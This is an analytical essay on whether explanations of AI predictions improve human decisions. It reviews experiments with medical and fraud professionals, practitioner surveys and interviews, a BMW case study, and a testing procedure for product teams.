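Some experiments with professionals have found clear gains. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned radiologists and Siemens factory workers to see an AI score either alone or with a heatmap of the suspicious areas. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared dermatologists' diagnoses when they saw only the AI's predictions with their diagnoses when they also saw explanations.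 *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a less favourable result from a study of neurosurgeons reading brain scans.

| Task | Participants | Change when explanations were added to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in circuit boards | 48 factory workers | +7.7 points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) |
| Finding lung lesions in X-rays | 113 radiologists | +4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) |
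| Diagnosing melanoma | 76 dermatologists | +2.8 points, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013) |
| Reading brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | +0.8 points, from 87.7% to 88.5% (not significant) |

The results from the factory and the fraud desk may differ because factory workers can check the explanations more easily. A heatmap directs a worker to one spot on a circuit board, where a missing component is easy to see. A fraud analyst who is told that a shipping address is new can confirm it, but many honest customers also have new addresses. The neurosurgeons had heatmaps too, so pointing to a location isn't always enough. Even among the dermatologists, 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

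*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by language models made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones.

### How supporters of explanations respond

Senoner and colleagues argue that much of the earlier research used laypeople or oversimplified tasks, or compared people using explained AI with people working alone. This is a fair criticism of many studies, but it doesn't apply to the fraud experiments, which used professionals, real payments and a score-only condition.

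*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that explanations help only when they give people information they lack. It reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged the sentiment of texts. The explanations added little that the participants didn't already use, and performance hardly improved. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss. A product team can run that first test before paying for an explainer. The paper's argument agrees with Amarasinghe and colleagues' own account of why the fraud explanations failed.

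Explanations might also help people learn over time. The fraud analysts normally get regular feedback on their mistakes, but the experiment gave them none. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that analysts might learn to use explanations better with training and feedback. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that after seeing explanations of an AI's overall logic, domain experts judged their own ability more accurately and made better choices about which tasks to delegate to it. A fraud experiment that measures only decisions on individual payments would miss that effect.

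Newer and seemingly more favourable evidence on generative AI comes from *AutoAnalysis*, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse results from 420 papers. AI improved human performance more in experiments where it gave explanations (p = .002). But these gains were measured against people who had no AI, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and do not claim that the explanations caused the larger gains.

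### Debugging and appeals

The fraud experiments tested explanations with experts making quick decisions. A developer debugging the same fraud model may spend an hour on one payment, so a 16-second delay doesn't matter. To test explainers for debugging, a team could plant a fault in the model, such as a feature that reveals the answer, and compare how many developers find it with and without SHAP.

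Appeals are different because the customer can supply facts the model lacked. If an explanation shows that a mismatched address raised the score, a customer who has just moved can say so. A retailer could show explanations in a random half of appeals, then compare the two halves on how many wrongly blocked payments its staff release and how many frauds they let through.

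## How product teams choose and check explainers

Product teams choose their own explainers and seldom run trials like the fraud trials, in which researchers chose the explainers and measured their effect on analysts. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people with experience of using explainers about a recent project. Most had picked a method because it was easy to implement or popular, and nearly half did not know how to check the quality of its explanations.

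### What 34 users of explainers reported

Respondents could give several answers to each question. These are the main ones:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Rigorous research and testing behind it | 29.4% |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
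| | Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| | Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| | Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| | Did not check | 23.5% |
| What difficulties did you have? | Did not know how to check quality | 44.1% |
| | Hard to explain the results to end users | 44.1% |
| | Hard to fit explanations into existing work | 38.2% |

The most common check is to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests whether they are plausible rather than whether they are faithful to the model. Eight people did no check, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

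Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents (76.5%) said explanations had helped at least moderately. Since 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, at least seven must have given both answers. They may be right that explanations helped, because an explanation can point a developer to a bug that the developer then confirms in some other way. But a developer could give the same rating to a convincing explanation that was wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

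Only six of the 34 respondents worked in industry, while 24 worked in academia. The published results don't separate the two groups, so the 15 people who could not check quality might include all six industry respondents or none. The survey is therefore mostly evidence about academics who use explainers. Moshkovitz and colleagues go too far when they contrast academia's metrics with the "practitioners" who ignore them, because most of those practitioners are academics.

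The main figures exclude another nine respondents who had used only models that people can read by design. Seven said the method had helped significantly, and two said moderately. The group is too small to show that readable models work better, but its members did not have to check whether an explanation matched the model.

### More new methods than ways to judge them

The same researchers' review of 617 papers suggests that users get so little guidance because most research focuses on new methods. By the language model's count, 77% of the papers mainly offered a new method, while only 17% proposed a new way to evaluate explanations and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. About three-quarters claimed to show a practical benefit, such as finding a bug, but few had tested it with users.

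These figures cover more than explainers. Half of the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are readable by design, and only a quarter were mainly about explaining black boxes.

Researchers and users also concentrate on different methods. Feature attribution was the main subject of 18% of the papers, but 70.6% of the survey's respondents had used it. More papers dealt with concept-based explanations (31%), which describe a model using ideas people would recognise, or mechanistic interpretability (19%), which studies a model's internal computations. Much of this work requires access to the model's internals, so teams that rent their models can't use it.

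Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put clear goals and evaluation ahead of new methods, and they answer three objections:

- Many existing methods are misleading, so theory built on them would be wasted. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests, which future methods will need too.
- Quick experiments help practitioners sooner than theory that takes years. They reply that without principles, researchers spend those years on dead ends.
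- Deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning had benchmarks that clearly showed progress, and explanation research does not.

The last reply is the most convincing, because automated tests of explainers often disagree. The problem it raises is less serious for a product team than for a research field. A team that wants its staff to release more wrongly blocked payments can count how many they release, without waiting for researchers to agree on what an explanation is.

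### Interviews with people who build products

Two interview studies involved people closer to product teams. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, for 35 to 55 minutes each. They discarded two further interviews with doctoral students, who had too little industry experience.

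Eight of the 14 had no standard practice for providing explanations. Some used SHAP or LIME with technical colleagues, but there was no comparable method for end users. Ten of the 14 found it hard to communicate with people without a technical background, and seven complained that there was no standard approach.

The practitioners also thought explanations had drawbacks. Nine mentioned security or privacy, including the risk that detailed explanations would help car-insurance fraudsters avoid detection. Seven said that making a model explainable reduces its accuracy. Habiba and colleagues recorded these opinions but did not measure accuracy.

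For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on language software between December 2023 and September 2024. Their participant table lists ten from industry and five from academia, but their limitations section counts nine and six. All 15 had used methods that involve altering the input and observing the output. Eight named SHAP and seven named LIME.

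Eleven of the 15 interviewees said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. In the survey, 76.5% found explanations helpful. Both findings can be true, because a method can help moderately and still fall short. The subject matter may also have contributed to the difference. Interviewees said that the usual methods become impractical for large language models, that explanations are worse for languages other than English, and that some software packages are poorly maintained. Industry interviewees also struggled to work out what the EU AI Act requires of them. Most of the projects they described were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to jobs, so the study is weaker evidence about chatbots.

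Both teams recruited partly through their own contacts and referrals, so their counts aren't reliable estimates of how common each problem is across companies. But the survey and both interview studies found that people struggle to explain results to non-specialists, so that problem is unlikely to be specific to one sample.

### Engineers as the audience

An earlier study suggests that many companies had avoided this problem by keeping explanations in-house. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) cites 2020 work by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that most deployed explanations served machine-learning engineers debugging a model and seldom the people affected by its decisions. Haas and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that it is hard to get feedback from people with little time and little knowledge of machine learning.

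People with technical knowledge can still misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use the SHAP package and InterpretML's readable models. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others try to find such problems with the tools, and then surveyed 197. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this study when they warn that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. The study covered a readable model as well as an explainer, so replacing a black box with a readable model may not be enough to prevent misreading.

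### How BMW chose an explanation

Haas and colleagues propose a six-phase process that starts with the people who will read the explanations, and they tried it on goodwill requests at BMW Group. Dealers make these requests when a car breaks down after its warranty has expired, asking BMW to pay part of the repair. Of 688,879 past requests, a rule-based system settled 50.7% and human assessors decided the rest.

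BMW already had a model that recommends what percentage of a goodwill claim to pay, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. It matched assessors' past decisions closely, but it combined many decision trees in a way nobody could follow, and the people responsible for goodwill were reluctant to rely on it. Under the planned system, the assessor and the model would decide independently, and the assessor could consult an explanation when they disagreed. Since the model learned from past decisions, an explanation can show how it imitates assessors but not whether a payment is good for BMW.

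#### Finding the readers and asking what they want

In the first phase, the team identified six groups and sorted them into three roles. Assessors use the recommendations, and IT specialists build and run the system. The third role is the "model breakers", who check the model against company policy. They are managers, internal auditors, and business specialists at headquarters and in national sales companies.

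In the second phase, 36 people from these groups rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation, including rules, counterfactuals and similar past cases. The median answer was almost always "agree" that the explanation would be useful. The exception was feature attribution for single requests, where IT specialists and model breakers answered "strongly agree". Assessors answered "agree", and their answers differed significantly from those of the other groups.

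The team said it chose feature attribution because all groups expected it to serve them best. The ratings don't quite support that, because the assessors gave all six kinds of explainer the same median rating. The choice mostly followed the preferences of people who would build or audit the system, although assessors would use it most. Haas and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not fully understand how the methods differed.

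#### Designing the display and building the service

For the third phase, the team calculated SHAP values with Kernel SHAP and designed two charts and two texts to display them. In a later survey of 23 people, about half of the respondents, and nearly two-thirds of the assessors among them, preferred a text that contrasts the features supporting the dealer's request with those favouring a lower payment. The researchers had not expected people to prefer this text, since it ranks the features without showing how much each one contributed. They had also expected people to want rules, because BMW already used a rule-based system. They now think that experience with the old system, which had grown very complicated, put people off rules.

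In the fourth phase, the team built the explainer as a separate service. An explanation took up to 25 seconds and used about 10 GB of memory. The delay was acceptable because assessors rarely open a request the moment it arrives, but it would be too long for a product that has to explain a decision while the customer waits.

#### Testing the explanations

The fifth phase covered stability and faithfulness. The team made small changes to figures such as the mileage, the car's age and the cost of parts in 100 test requests. The model's recommendation changed in at most 1% of them, but the features listed as most important changed more often:

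| Features compared | Changed for labour costs | Changed for parts costs |
|---|---|---|
| Top two | 4% | 0% |
| Top three | 12% | 18% |
| Top five | 47% | 53% |

Haas and colleagues considered this stable enough, largely because the top two features seldom changed. However, the text lists the features whose SHAP values are in the highest or lowest 15%, which with 26 features means up to four on each side. Two assessors with nearly identical requests could therefore read noticeably different reasons. A shorter list would have fitted the test results better. The team also reports no repeat runs on unchanged requests, so some of the variation may be sampling noise from Kernel SHAP.

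To test faithfulness, the team ran a deletion test on 578 requests. The model's error rose sharply when they removed the top-ranked feature and kept rising as they removed more. The sharp first rise supports the explainer's faithfulness, but the continued rise is weaker evidence because removing features in almost any order tends to increase the error, and the team does not report results for a random order.

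#### Asking whether people trust it

In the final phase, the same survey of 23 people asked about the system as a whole. The median answer was "agree" to three statements: that the explanation increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them finish faster. Haas and colleagues conclude that all the roles agreed, because their test found no significant difference between them. With only 11 assessors and six people in each of the other two roles, the test could easily miss a difference.

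The team did not measure whether assessors decided faster or better, and did not compare explained recommendations with recommendations alone. The fraud analysts also felt better informed with explanations, but their decisions did not measurably improve. Agreement with the second statement could be a warning sign, since an assessor who follows a recommendation because it comes with an explanation may also follow a wrong one. Haas and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest monitoring whether assessors start to accept, or reject, nearly everything the model recommends. BMW funded the study and employed two of its five authors.

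The BMW process is still a useful model for other teams because it involved asking several groups what they needed and testing the software before asking people to trust it. However, it did not include a final test on the task itself.

### A procedure for a product team

Suppose a retailer's appeals clerks decide whether to release payments that a fraud filter has blocked. The filter belongs to a supplier and returns only a score. The retailer wants to know whether to show the clerks an explanation.

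#### Name the user and the decision

The team should write down what a clerk would do differently after reading the explanation, such as "If a mismatched address raised the score, the clerk asks for proof of address." If nobody can write such a sentence, the clerks probably don't need an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend also specifying what the reader of an explanation has the authority to change. A clerk who can release a payment but can't retrain the filter will probably need a different explanation from a data scientist who may be able to replace the filter but never speaks to the customer.

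#### Choose a method that the access permits

If the team can see only the filter's scores, it can use Kernel SHAP to suggest which of the 30 features a clerk should ask about. It can then send the supplier one altered payment to check whether that feature made the difference. If the retailer trained its own filter, it should try a readable model first. The team should also check that somebody still maintains the software, and record the explainer's settings and the filter's version so that it can repeat an explanation.

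#### Test faithfulness

The team decides what would count as failure before seeing any results. It might take 200 past appeals, replace the top-ranked feature in each with a typical value, and separately do the same with a randomly chosen feature. If replacing the top-ranked feature lowers the score more in 180 of the 200 cases, the explainer's rankings reflect something the filter uses. If that happens in only 110, the explainer is barely better than chance and the team should reject it. The team then repeats some explanations on the same payments and on slightly altered ones, and displays only as many features as stay the same across the repeats.

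#### Check that people can read it

The team should show the clerks finished explanations of real payments, since BMW's respondents expressed clearer preferences once they had concrete examples. It should also test whether the clerks understand the display, not just ask whether they like it. The team can ask five clerks what would happen to a payment's score if the address matched, then compare their answers with the score the filter gives. If three of them get it wrong, the team should redesign the display before testing anything else.

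#### Test it on the task

For the last test, the team needs appeals with known answers, such as past cases that a senior investigator has settled. Clerks see the explanation for a random half of them, and the team compares the clerks' errors and time taken on the two halves.

The number of appeals the team needs depends on the smallest improvement worth having. Suppose clerks are right 80% of the time with the score alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 200 appeals in each half. Detecting a rise to 85% takes about 900 in each half. At 20 appeals a day, the smaller test would take 20 working days and the larger one 90.

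If the explanation passes, the team can release it and track how often clerks follow the filter. If agreement jumped from 70% to 95%, the team would have reason to check whether clerks had stopped using their own judgment. If the explanation makes no measurable difference, the team can leave it off the clerks' screens. Data scientists may still find it useful for debugging, but that use needs a separate test.
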